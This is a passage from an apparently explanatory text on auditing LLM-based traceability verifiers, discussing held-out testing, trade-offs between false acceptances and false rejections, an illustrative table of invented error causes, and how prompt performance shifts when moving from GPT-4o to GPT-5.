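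When an auditor compares many prompts, the best score is partly due to luck, so the chosen prompt needs to be tested on a held-out set. In *TraceLLM*, GPT-4o mini's final prompt had a recall of 0.78 on the validation set and 0.59 on new pairs, and its F2 score fell from 0.70 to 0.57. Once an auditor has used a held-out set to choose between prompts, that set becomes part of the development data, and the next change needs to be tested on new pairs.

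Counting only one kind of error can make a worse prompt look better. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o for an explanation and a repair as well as a verdict, its false acceptances on MBPP fell from 19 to almost none, but its false rejections rose from 184 to 451. By the original labels, that is about 14 extra false rejections for each false acceptance prevented.

The total number of mistakes can also hide what a change has done. Suppose the hypothetical verifier from the first section gets a new instruction to ignore signals in the trigger condition, with these invented results on 1,000 links:

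| Cause | Mistakes before | Mistakes after |
|---|---|---|
| Shared term in another role | 30 | 8 |
| Partial coverage | 18 | 17 |
| Guess from a name | 12 | 12 |
| Different wording | 12 | 25 |
| Added demand | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 80 | 71 |

The total number of errors falls by only nine. If 29 wrong verdicts became right and 20 right ones became wrong, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The causes of the errors are more informative than the total. The instruction appears to have prevented most of the shared-term mistakes, but the verifier now rejects more candidates that use different wording. The auditor might keep the instruction, add a glossary, and test the two together.

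A prompt that works well with one model can work less well with a newer one. Banerjee and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the older method that checks one file at a time. On a tourism project, precision rose from 40.9% to 53.8%, but recall fell from 73.4% to 54.9%. On a healthcare project, both rose. The tourism result suggests that a warning written to stop one model from accepting too many false links could make a stricter successor reject too many true ones, so the auditor should also test the new model without the warning.
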